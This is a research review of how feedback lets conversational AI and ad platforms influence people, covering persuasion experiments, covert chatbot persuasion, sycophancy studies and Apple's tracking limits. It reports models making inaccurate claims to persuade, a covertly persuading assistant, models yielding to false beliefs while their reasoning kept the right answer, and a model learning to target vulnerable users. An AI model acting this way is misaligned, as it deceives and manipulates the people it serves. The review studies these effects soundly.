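*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most participants talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. These participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns, where a turn is one message from the person and one reply from the model.

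Other participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.1 and 6.9 points compared with a control group. Conversations with the same models moved people by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage in two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on schools. A single generic message, a message tailored to the reader's background and a six-turn argument all moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about two points, so they probably would have detected an advantage as large as the one in the UK. Another version, in which the chatbot asked people about their own experiences and offered no arguments, depended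 most on people's replies but often had the weakest effect.

Other evidence does not settle the disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between single messages and conversations in how well models did against human persuaders, but it included only four conversational set-ups. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested five-turn conversations in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and found that they reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attack by 0.38 standard deviations. The control group combined people who read a fact sheet with people who chatted about something irrelevant, so the figure does not isolate the effect of conversation.

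### Feedback or more information?

A seven-turn conversation differs from a 200-word message in several ways besides feedback. It takes longer, it usually contains more facts, and people have to pay enough attention to write replies.

The UK results suggest that much of the advantage comes from information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to focus on facts and evidence, the average effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Across the eight persuasion strategies they tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true, and the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts.

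Giving models information about people in advance helped much less. Some models received a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also trained on data that included details such as age and party. On average, this personalization added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. But models without this information could still read people's replies, so the result does not show how much the replies contributed to the effect.

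A training experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a better hint. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this added 2.3 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points. It also added about 1.2 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, those would explain only about 0.3 of the 2.3 points. Some of the rest may have come from choosing replies that suited what the person had just written, though the reward model may also have given higher scores to wording that works on everyone. With commercial models, the method added only 0.6 points.

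In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) changed how much a chatbot could say while keeping the number of replies it received about the same. The models normally answered almost instantly, with 294 words per message. In one version, they wrote about 55 words and waited 92 seconds, to match elite human debaters. Conversations still lasted about six and a half turns, but the number of checkable claims fell from 37 to 12 and the persuasive effect shrank by 4.2 points, from about 14. So a sizeable part of the effect depended on how much or how fast the AI wrote. The other ten points or so could have come from feedback, attention or the remaining 12 claims.

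Among the people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Other researchers have drawn on the same set of information but varied whether people could choose what they read. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, recruited 716 British adults who were neutral towards the vaccines or against them. Everyone read four short question-and-answer dialogues. Half chose the questions that interested them, and the other half got a random selection. Choosing made no detectable difference. Across both groups, the share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell from 53% to 44%.

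An earlier French experiment found that a chatbot with a menu of questions beat a control text, but that text was only 90 words long. Brand and Stafford's result suggests that the chatbot did better because it gave people more information or because they spent more time on it. However, picking from a menu reveals far less about a reader than writing a reply does, and the chatbot gave only prewritten answers.

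*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with an essay that presented the same five facts about recycling or public transport. People rated the chatbot more highly, and it made the topic seem more important to them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared a live conversation about a dilemma with a fixed AI-written passage that covered overlapping points, shown in the same chat window with the text box disabled. It reports that talking with the model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. In both studies, only the people in the conversation wrote anything, so neither study separates the effect of feedback from the effect of the effort of replying.

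An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning people to three versions of the same argument.

- In a live chat, the model reads each reply before it writes the next message.
- In a scripted exchange, people see prewritten messages one at a time and write a response to each, knowing that the model will not read it.
- In a reading version, people see the same prewritten messages at the same pace and write nothing.

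The researchers would hold the number of words, claims and minutes equal. Comparing the live chat with the scripted exchange would then measure what feedback adds, and comparing the scripted exchange with the reading version would measure the effect of writing responses. The study would need to be large. Argyle and colleagues had about 300 people per version and could detect differences of roughly 1.5 points. Detecting half a point would take nine times as many people, or about 2,700 per version.

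### When people are not there to be persuaded

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss or read about a chosen issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation.

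This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a small effect, similar to a campaign ad's. At the end, another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the second group answered the survey straight after the conversation. The covert effect was larger, at about 0.10, among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the day before the final survey, but it was still less than a third of the open effect.

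The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention. More exposure did not seem to make it more persuasive. The third of users whose earlier chats suggested the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A chatbot may not learn why someone opposes basic income from eight weeks of messages about recipes and work, even if it learns a lot about other things.

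Users also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that made the chatbot push harder could lose more users.

### Agreement in long conversations

Adapting to people can also mean giving in to them. Training made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025, but a model can become more agreeable during a conversation even when its weights stay the same.

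In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, or who took a stereotype for granted. The simulated user challenged the model under test with a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often commercial models collapsed, meaning they stated the user's belief as true. The figures for false facts also include the 2% to 8% of cases in which a model never gave the correct answer.

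| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These totals can only rise as a conversation goes on, so they do not prove that models get weaker. On false facts, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed between turns 6 and 10 in 27% of the conversations where it had held out until then. Between turns 21 and 25, the figure was 17%. The risk was also lower after turn 10 for the other three models, perhaps because the remaining questions were the ones they answered most firmly. Long conversations seem dangerous mainly because they give a persistent user more attempts.

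Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, even though the model agreed with the user.

The simulated user also succeeded substantially more often when it adapted each challenge to the model's last reply than when it followed a prewritten script. This is fairly direct evidence that reading replies helps a persuader, although the target here was a language model. Real users are rarely so persistent, and conversations in WildChat average only 2.5 turns.

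### Agreement and memory

A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can make it more likely to side with the user in a later one. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's history. Adding a short memory profile of the student made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to side with the person asking. The increase was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

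When the researchers added conversations that came from no real user, agreement still rose by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini, so a long history may make some models more agreeable whatever it contains. But political explanations leaned further towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views.

The content of the memory also affects sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) describes models that repeat a false belief from a user's stored profile, or defer to a user whose profile claims expertise, even though the user's new question asked for neither. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) shows that memory can also preserve corrections. With a memory system called Zep, the assistant gave sycophantic answers to 24.8% of a set of moral questions if it had supported the user's mistake in the earlier conversation, and to 15.7% if it had pushed back. Sycophancy fell sharply in every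 system tested when the user had admitted the mistake.

These studies measured what models write, and there is less evidence on how a model's memory affects people. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice on five consecutive days. People whose chatbot had access to earlier conversations, or to their answers to a survey, sought advice and shared information differently from the rest.

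Limiting training feedback would not stop a chatbot from adapting within a conversation. If a company stopped training on its users' reactions, its chatbot would still read that a man drives 40 miles to work and address his worry in the next message. It would also keep any persuasive skill it had gained from earlier training or from people who were never its users. The UK reward model, for example, learned from paid survey participants. A separate rule could restrict what a chatbot remembers between conversations, but a chatbot needs to use a person's replies to hold a conversation.

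## What happened when advertisers lost detailed and prompt feedback

A platform that shows an ad usually cannot tell whether it led to a sale, because people buy the product on another company's site or app. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, therefore relies on shops to report purchases. In April 2021 Apple restricted these reports on its phones. Apple did this to protect privacy, not to limit influence, but the policy is probably the closest thing so far to a large trial of limiting feedback.

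### How a purchase report steers an ad

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta uses the reports. A shop adds a few lines of code, called a pixel, to its website to report purchases to Meta. Meta trains a model on these purchases to predict who else is likely to buy, then aims to spend the shop's budget on those people. It updates the predictions as new purchases come in, so the shop does not need to know in advance who its customers are.

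Suppose Meta shows an ad for running shoes to 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 run regularly. If 2% of the runners and 0.1% of the others buy the shoes, Meta receives reports of 290 purchases, 200 of them by runners. Once it has learned that runners are more likely to buy, it can show the ad to another 10,000 runners and expect about 200 purchases. Another 10,000 people chosen at random would make about 29.

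To learn the pattern, Meta has to know which people bought the shoes. If it knew only that there were 290 purchases, it could tell how well the ad did overall, but not whom to show it to next.

### What Apple restricted

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, which apps could once read by default. If a shop's app sent Meta the identifier with a purchase, Meta could match the purchase to someone who had clicked on the shop's ad. Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy, introduced with iOS 14.5, requires apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If someone refuses, the app cannot read the identifier and Meta cannot make the match. According to research reported by 9to5Mac, the share of Apple users in the United States whom advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%.

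For ads that promote apps, Apple offers a replacement called SKAdNetwork, which sends reports without identifying anyone.

1. The phone keeps a record of the ads a person has seen or tapped.
2. If the person installs the advertised app and opens it, the phone gives the credit to one ad, usually the most recent.
3. The app sums up what the person does in a single number, the conversion value. One value might mean that the person finished the tutorial, and another that they bought something.
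4. Once the app has stopped updating the value for 24 hours, the phone waits for up to another 24 hours and then sends one report to the company that placed the ad.

The total delay after the last update was therefore 24 to 48 hours, according to Apple's *Receiving ad attributions and postbacks*. There are 64 possible conversion values, so each carries at most 6 bits, much less than a full purchase history but far more than the 0.11 bits in an Upworthy reader's response. The greater loss for advertisers was no longer knowing whose behaviour the value described.

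Apple also withheld the value when too few people had installed the app through a campaign. Adjust's *What is SKAN 4 crowd anonymity?* explains that advertisers then received a blank, which they came to call the "dreaded null". Apple's *Measuring performance of ads on the App Store* acknowledges that these thresholds may limit the information smaller developers get. It recommends a separate, more detailed reporting tool for them, but that tool covers only ads bought from Apple.

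The delay serves the same purpose as the thresholds. Apple's *Using AdAttributionKit to measure app ad performance* says that the delay makes a report harder to tie to a particular person or device. If reports arrived at once, an advertiser could match each one's arrival time to its own records of when people opened the app.

### Later versions gave more detail and took longer

Version 4 of SKAdNetwork, which works on iOS 16.1 and later, can send up to three reports about the same person. The table combines details from Adjust and Segwise, two companies that help advertisers measure app campaigns.

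| Report | Days covered after the app is first opened | Wait after that period ends | Most detailed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 | 24–48 hours | One of 64 |
| 2 | 3–7 | 24–144 hours | Low, medium or high |
| 3 | 8–35 | 24–144 hours | Low, medium or high |

An advertiser now learns something about what people do up to 35 days after they first open an app, but the last report does not arrive until about day 36 to 41. Even the first report takes three or four days unless the app ends the measurement period early.

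Reports now have four levels of detail instead of a single cut-off, depending on how many people installed the app through the ad. Medium-sized campaigns that would previously have received no value may now get a low, medium or high one, which carries at most 1.6 bits of information. According to Apple's *SKAdNetwork 4 release notes*, each ad can also carry a four-digit code, and the report includes two, three or four of its digits. An advertiser could give runners and non-runners different codes and compare the totals. It could compare 100 groups with two digits and 10,000 with four, so a large advertiser can still learn a lot about kinds of people without identifying anyone.

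AdAttributionKit, which Apple launched with iOS 17.4, builds on the same system and also covers app stores other than Apple's. It keeps the delays, the 64 values and the thresholds. With iOS 18, Apple added reports on people who return to an app they already have, and in 2025 it added some geographical data. Adjust's *WWDC 26* (2026) found no notable measurement changes in Apple's announcements that June. Since 2021, Apple has mostly loosened its limits on detail while keeping or lengthening the delays.

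### Purchases against clicks at Meta

Wernerfelt and colleagues measured what advertisers would lose if Meta stopped optimizing the delivery of their ads for purchases. They ran the experiment in 70,909 campaigns for a week in autumn 2021. From each campaign they took two random samples, each with 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget. Meta showed the ads to people who seemed likely to buy in one sample, and to people who seemed likely to click in the other.

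Within each sample, 10% of people could not see the campaign's ads. When one of those ads won the auction for a place in their feed, Meta showed them the second-place ad instead. Comparing their purchases with those of the other 90% showed how many customers the ads had gained, excluding people who would have bought the product anyway.

Most of the experiments were far too small to be informative on their own, with a median of seven buyers among the people who could see the purchase-optimized ads. The researchers therefore pooled them to estimate how the true effects were distributed. The median campaign gained 26.2 extra customers per $1,000 spent, or one for every $38.16. Optimizing for clicks instead reduced the median campaign's gain by 6.2 customers per $1,000. Subtracting one median from the other leaves about 20 customers per $1,000, or one for every $49.93, so each customer costs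 31% more.

About 90% of campaigns did worse when they were optimized for clicks instead of purchases. The other 10% may have done better because a model that looks for likely buyers can spend money on people who would have bought anyway.

Small advertisers, those who had spent less than about $13,500 on Meta in the previous eight weeks, lost more customers per dollar.

| | Extra customers per $1,000, optimizing for purchases | Customers lost by switching to clicks | Rise in cost per customer |
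|---|---|---|---|
| Small advertisers | 80.9 | 17.6 | 28% |
| Large advertisers | 13.5 | 3.8 | 39% |

However, the large advertisers lost more in percentage terms. Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer the absolute figures because percentages calculated from two separate medians are hard to compare. The small advertisers could lose much more in absolute terms because their ads initially gained six times as many customers per dollar.

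Two of the four researchers, Wernerfelt and Moakler, worked for Meta at the time, and Moakler owned shares in it. Meta has an interest in showing that tracking is valuable to small businesses. It could check the paper for confidential information but could not block its findings. The random assignment and large sample give some reason to trust the results, although outsiders cannot rerun the experiment.

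The main analysis also leaves out campaigns with too few purchases for Meta's method to work as intended. Meta recommends at least 50 a week, and 63% of campaigns seemed to fall short. In the full sample, each customer cost more to acquire, but the percentage loss was similar.

### What happened after Apple's change

*Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) studied Apple's policy itself, using data on about 2,200 advertisers. Recorded purchases fell sharply and the cost per recorded purchase rose by about 50%, but these figures are unreliable because the policy also stopped Meta from recording some purchases. The study therefore used clicks, which Meta can always count, to compare each advertiser's purchase-optimized campaigns with the same advertiser's click-optimized ones, which depended much less on outside data. The click rate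 of the purchase-optimized campaigns fell by 0.52 percentage points relative to the click-optimized ones, or 37% of an earlier rate of 1.4%.

Much of the 37% seems to reflect rising click rates in the comparison group. An earlier version of the study, *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (Aridor and Che, 2024), reports that the click rate of purchase-optimized ads fell by only 7.7% from its own past level, though the two figures come from somewhat different samples. The method assumes that, without Apple's policy, purchase-optimized ads would have improved as much as click-optimized ads did. The two kinds of campaign had followed similar trends before the policy, which supports the assumption, but it would fail if Meta responded to the policy by working harder on click-optimized ads.

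Advertisers adapted mainly by moving their spending between platforms. Those who had relied most on Meta shifted about 5 percentage points more of their spending to Google than other advertisers did, with no detectable shift to TikTok. Hardly any switched from purchase-optimized to click-optimized campaigns. Meta had begun using statistical estimates for the purchases it could no longer track, and advertisers evidently thought optimizing for these was still better than optimizing for clicks.

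Shops that depended on Meta also appear to have lost sales. Across 1,801 shopping sites, revenue at those with an above-median share from Meta fell by 39% relative to the rest. In the version accepted by *Management Science*, Aridor and colleagues (2025) give a range of 8% to 40%, depending on the method. The top of that range is hard to attribute to ads alone, because only about 1% of revenue at the median site, and 18% at the 95th percentile, came from visits that started on Facebook or Instagram. These figures would miss purchases that ads can lead people to make later by another route. But shops that relied on Meta may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their sales after 2021.

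The pattern within shops fits the theory better. In a smaller sample of 222 online shops, Aridor and Che found that orders from new customers fell by 26% at the shops most dependent on Facebook, relative to the others, after allowing for changes in ad spending. Orders from repeat customers showed no clear fall. A platform most needs to know who has already bought a product when it is looking for new people who might like it.

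### Separating delay, detail and identity

Neither study isolates a single property of feedback, and they changed different things.

| | Meta experiment | Apple's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal used to choose the audience | Clicks instead of purchases | Still purchases, some of them estimated |
| Volume of the signal | Higher, since more people click than buy | Lower |
| Latency | Lower, since people click before they buy | Higher for app ads |
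| Link to a person | Kept | Lost for people who refused tracking |
| Who was affected | A small part of each campaign | Every advertiser using data from Apple's phones |

The Meta experiment gave the ad system a faster and more plentiful signal, and the ads became less effective. An ad platform that learns from many clicks is worse at selling than one that learns from fewer, later purchases, because clicks are a poorer proxy for what the advertiser wants. The experiment provides no evidence about delay, since Meta received purchase reports in real time throughout.

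It also differs from what Apple's policy did in practice. Aridor and colleagues think the experiment probably overstates the policy's effect on ads, because real campaigns kept using estimates to optimize for purchases. Wernerfelt and colleagues point out that their click-optimized sample still used some outside purchase data as inputs, so losing all such data might have a larger effect than they measured.

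Apple's policy reduced the volume and detail of feedback, broke its link to individuals and, for app ads, delayed it. The delay probably mattered least. Bandit theory suggests that waiting a day or two does little harm when tastes are stable, and Kuaishou's ad system could handle purchases up to 30 days late as long as it could match each one to a click. SKAdNetwork's delays apply to ads for apps, but most of the firms that Aridor and colleagues studied were online shops. These firms' losses are therefore more likely to come from missing links between people and purchases than from waiting. To test this properly, a platform would have to delay identified purchase reports by two days for some campaigns and remove the identities, without a delay, for others.

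### Influence or better matching?

The purchase reports in the Meta experiment helped Meta find people whom the ads would persuade. They did not make the ads themselves more persuasive, since both samples saw the same ads. The result still measures influence, because it counts only people who bought something as a result of seeing the ad.

These people may or may not have benefited. Someone who needed running shoes and had not heard of the brand is probably better off. But if a casino's ads work best on people with a gambling problem, reports of who placed a bet will likewise lead a platform to target them. Williams and colleagues saw a language model learn to single out the few simulated users who rewarded harmful advice, which it could do only because it had information that distinguished them.

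Wernerfelt and colleagues looked for signs of good matches by counting purchases again during one week, six months later. Purchase-optimized ads still had a median of 8.9 extra customers per $1,000. Click-optimized ads had about 2.4 fewer, which raises the cost per long-term customer by 37%, from $112.69 to $154.77. The later purchases could mean that people liked what they had bought. They could also mean that the shops had kept showing people ads, or that some of the products were addictive, as the researchers acknowledge.

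The same figures suggest that purchase reports brought in more customers rather than more loyal ones. After six months, the number of extra customers was about 34% of the original number with purchase optimization (8.9 out of 26.2) and about 33% with click optimization (6.5 out of 20). These ratios are rough because they combine medians from separate distributions. Still, if purchase reports mainly improved the fit between people and products, one might expect a clearer difference.

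Neither study included a survey of whether customers were happy with what they bought. The effectiveness that advertisers lost was certainly influence over customers, and a good deal of it probably came from matching them with products they found useful, but nobody has measured how much.

### How far the platforms have recovered

The published data show little recovery in the first year and a half. The gap in click rates between the two kinds of campaign held steady through October 2022, when the data end, even though Meta was using estimated purchases throughout. The gap in revenue between more and less exposed shops also stayed roughly constant after the first three months.

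Later evidence is indirect. Meta's advertising revenue fell by about 1% in 2022, then grew by 16% in 2023 and 22% in 2024. Better modelling may have helped, but more users, more ads and more spending by large new advertisers would have helped too. Convincing evidence would require repeating the 2021 experiment with today's models and including people who have refused tracking.

Companies have also found other sources of feedback. Meta and TikTok opened shops inside their own apps, where they can see each purchase without a report from anyone else. PPC Land describes a July 2026 study by the economist Reinhold Kesler, who followed 580,000 apps for four years after Apple's change. The apps collected more data than before, and they did not make the switch from advertising to charging users that many people had expected. Firms can learn about people who refuse tracking from similar people who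 allow it, according to work cited in *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026). If enough runners agree to tracking, a platform can learn that runners buy running shoes without tracking the rest.

In Europe, platforms may regain some of the data they lost because more people agree to share it. *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (Reuters, 2026) reports the regulator's finding that Apple's own apps had more favourable consent prompts than other companies' apps. Apple agreed to change the wording, and the prompt will no longer include the word "track", according to a report quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026). From iOS 27.2, apps in the EU will also be able to ask again a year after someone has refused, according to *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026).

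## Designs for limiting feedback and what could replace it

Apple's policy changed the volume, delay and detail of purchase reports at the same time. A company or regulator trying to reduce a system's influence over people could choose which of these to change, and by how much.

The machine-learning competition site Kaggle offers a precedent for limiting feedback. Teams submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. To keep them from tuning their entries to quirks of the test data, Kaggle restricts how often they can resubmit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*). The aim is reliable scoring rather than safety, so any lesson for recommenders or chatbots is an inference.

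### Five designs

| Design | Example | What the system could no longer learn | What it could still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people in experiments | At most 10,000 people per test | Small differences, from any one test | Large differences, and small ones by pooling tests |
| Fewer updates | One update a month | Tactics that work for only hours or days | Lasting human weaknesses |
| A waiting period | Every reaction reaches the system 30 days late | How people are reacting to this week's events | Anything that stays true for a month |
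| Fewer bits per reaction | Only "yes" or "no" | How strongly people reacted, and why | Which version gets more "yes" answers, and from whom |
| Reports only on groups | Totals for at least 1,000 people | How a particular person reacted | What works on each kind of person |

If 10,000 people are split between two versions and the click rate is 5%, a test can reliably detect only a relative increase in clicks of about 25% or more. But if 100 such tests compare teasing headlines with plain ones, pooling them gives data on a million people and lowers the threshold to about 2.5%. A cap on feedback would therefore have to restrict pooling too. Even then, a tenfold cut may remove only about 40% of the gain from picking the best version.

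A cap on the number of people in a test protects small groups better than large ones. If 2% of users have a gambling problem, a test on 10,000 people split between two versions includes about 100 of them per version. The test could reliably detect a tactic's effect on these users only if it more than tripled their click rate. The company would find it just as hard to notice that a new version was harming them.

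A cap on updates limits how often a system changes, but each change can still be any size. When tastes are stable, a few updates work almost as well as constant ones.

After a year, a 30-day wait withholds only the latest month of reactions, which is 8% of the total. The system might also predict the missing reactions from early signals, unless the wait applies to those too.

### How few bits a choice takes

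A cap on bits has a firm mathematical basis. Let W stand for the facts about what people respond to, F for their feedback and M for the model after training. If the model learns about people only through the feedback, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; F) ≤ H(F)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one thing reveals about another, and H(F) is the total information in the feedback. A system cannot learn more about people from feedback than the feedback contains, whatever the training method. The limit applies only to new learning, and a language model has already learned a good deal about persuasion from the text it trained on.

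A system can do a lot with very few bits. The average Upworthy test collected about 1,800 bits, from about 16,600 readers at 0.11 bits each. Choosing one of four or five headlines takes only about 2 bits, and choosing one of 500 takes 9. The rest helped average out chance. If an outside body had run the test and told Upworthy only which headline had won, the site could have made the same choice. A cap on the bits that reach a system therefore does little if someone else can summarise the reactions first.

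### Limits on fitting to chance

A company that searches the same records over and over will find patterns that are only luck. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, work out how far this can mislead it. Suppose a company tries many rules for predicting who will click on an ad, scores them all on the same n people, and picks one. On average, the chosen rule's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by at most

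σ√(2I/n)

Here σ describes how much a single result can vary, and is at most 0.5 when each prediction is either right or wrong. I is the mutual information between the company's choice and the measured scores, and reflects how much the choice depends on luck. If the company chooses a rule before anyone looks at the data, I is zero, so there is no bias.

The formula measures I in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. With 10,000 people and 100 bits, I is 69.3 and the bound is

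0.5 × √(2 × 69.3/10,000) ≈ 0.06

So the company would overestimate the accuracy of its chosen rule by at most about 6 percentage points on average, even though 100 bits are enough to pick out one rule from about 10³⁰.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder method uses a similar idea to control repeated feedback.

1. A team submits its predictions, and the organiser works out their error rate on hidden answers.
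2. If the error rate beats the team's previous best by more than a margin η, the organiser reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, the organiser just repeats the previous best.

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a team can see only about 1/η improvements, however often it submits. To describe everything the team has learned, it is enough to list when each improvement came and what the new score was. For t submissions, this takes at most

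(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits

With a margin of 0.05 and 1,000 submissions, the limit is about 360 bits. Exact scores for 1,000 submissions, each based on 4,000 hidden answers, could carry up to about 12,000 bits.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a team that tries to cheat by submitting random guesses, keeping those that get more than half the answers right, and combining them by majority vote. With Kaggle's usual scores, the combined entry scored better and better on the hidden answers but did no better than chance on other data. With the Ladder, its score was only slightly inflated. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed, so honest teams would have lost little.

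The method is weaker if a team has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data needed to keep scores accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company might weaken a similar limit by dividing its tests among subsidiaries.

Both results limit how much a system fits chance patterns, but not how much it uses real human weaknesses. Russo and Zou define the true signal as whatever would appear again in fresh data, and noise as whatever would change. If a frightening ad really does draw in anxious people, it will win in almost every repetition of the test. The choice of ad then hardly depends on luck, so I is close to zero, and the ad is as effective as it looks.

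A site that used the Ladder for its own tests would miss individual improvements smaller than the margin, such as Airbnb's 0.3% gains, but it would still adopt a manipulative tactic with a large effect. The Ladder might make the site better at finding tactics that work, because it would waste less effort on results that were due to chance.

### Why bit caps protect small groups poorly

Suppose that 2% of a site's users are easy to exploit. Labelling each user as exploitable or not takes, on average,

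−0.02 × log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 × log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

because the answer is nearly always "no". A cap of one bit per person would allow seven times as much information as this requires. For 10,000 users, about 1,400 bits could identify all 200 of the exploitable ones.

If those users share a visible trait, the system needs even less feedback. Picking out the right trait from 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits in total, and the system can then recognise such users even if they have never given it feedback. The language model that Williams and colleagues trained used background information in this way to identify the 2% of its users who were exploitable. A cap on feedback tight enough to prevent this would also block most useful learning.

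Which bits of feedback a company keeps may matter more than how many. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, studied 7,601 users of the video app Kuaishou who had flagged at least one video as unwanted or reported it. They watched about the same share of a flagged video as of an unflagged one. If a rule let Kuaishou keep watch times but not flags, it would lose the signal that shows what people do not want.

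Flags also carry very little information. Over 95% of these users flagged less than 1% of the videos they saw, so each user's flags carry less than about 0.08 bits per video. A feedback limit could exempt flags while letting through almost no extra information. De Toni and colleagues use the flags to set a filter that keeps the expected share of unwanted videos below a chosen level.

People can abuse such a filter. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations with Kuaishou data that 1% of users could lower the quality of everyone else's recommendations by up to 20% by coordinating their flags. Setting the filter separately for each person reduced the damage. A rule that allowed only group reports would make this harder, unless the filter ran on each person's own device.

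### What differential privacy adds

Reports on groups can still reveal what one person did. If one report shows that 37 people in a group clicked, and a second report on the same group without Alice shows 36, then Alice clicked. Minimum group sizes like Apple's do not rule this out.

Differential privacy prevents it by adding random noise, so that a report depends very little on any one person. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, give the formal definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record. A method A is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results O,

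Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

If ε is 0.1, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely with Alice's record as without it. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows about Alice, which is its main advantage over setting a minimum group size.

Differential privacy deliberately leaves patterns in the population intact. In a standard example, retold in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and an insurer may then charge a smoker called Rick more. The study would have reached the same conclusion without Rick's data, so differential privacy does not protect him from the higher charge. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) adds that a model of the population can predict private facts about individuals quite accurately.

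In the same way, an ad platform could learn that people who gamble late at night respond to free bets. Suppose 120 out of 200 of them accept an offer. With ε at 0.1, the usual method adds noise to that count with a standard deviation of about 14. Whether the reported count is 106 or 134, the platform learns that the offer works on this group.

The formal guarantee also weakens for groups. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), the data of k people together are protected only at the level of kε. If ε is 0.1, the data of 200 people could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the guarantee is practically meaningless.

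Differential privacy could still prevent some targeting, because a platform that received only noisy totals would not know that Alice accepted a free bet last night. But if the rule covered only training, the platform could feed Alice's stored history into the model when choosing her next ad.

### Reusing old reactions

A company that can no longer collect many new reactions may have years of old ones. Off-policy evaluation uses records from an old system to estimate how a new one would have done. A common method gives more weight to cases that the new system would have produced more often:

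estimated score = (1/n) × the sum of rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here rᵢ is person i's reaction, aᵢ is what that person saw, and xᵢ is the information the system had about them. The old system showed them aᵢ with probability π₀, and the new one would show it with probability π.

Suppose a site showed each of 10,000 readers one of two headlines at random, A with 90% probability and B with 10%. To estimate how many clicks B would have received if everyone had seen it, the site counts each click on B ten times and ignores the clicks on A. The estimate is right on average, but it is based on only about 1,000 readers. The log contains no direct evidence about headlines the site never showed.

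The method works less well for long conversations, because it multiplies the weights of the individual replies. If a new chatbot is twice as likely as the old one to write each of ten replies, the conversation gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few conversations can then dominate the estimate.

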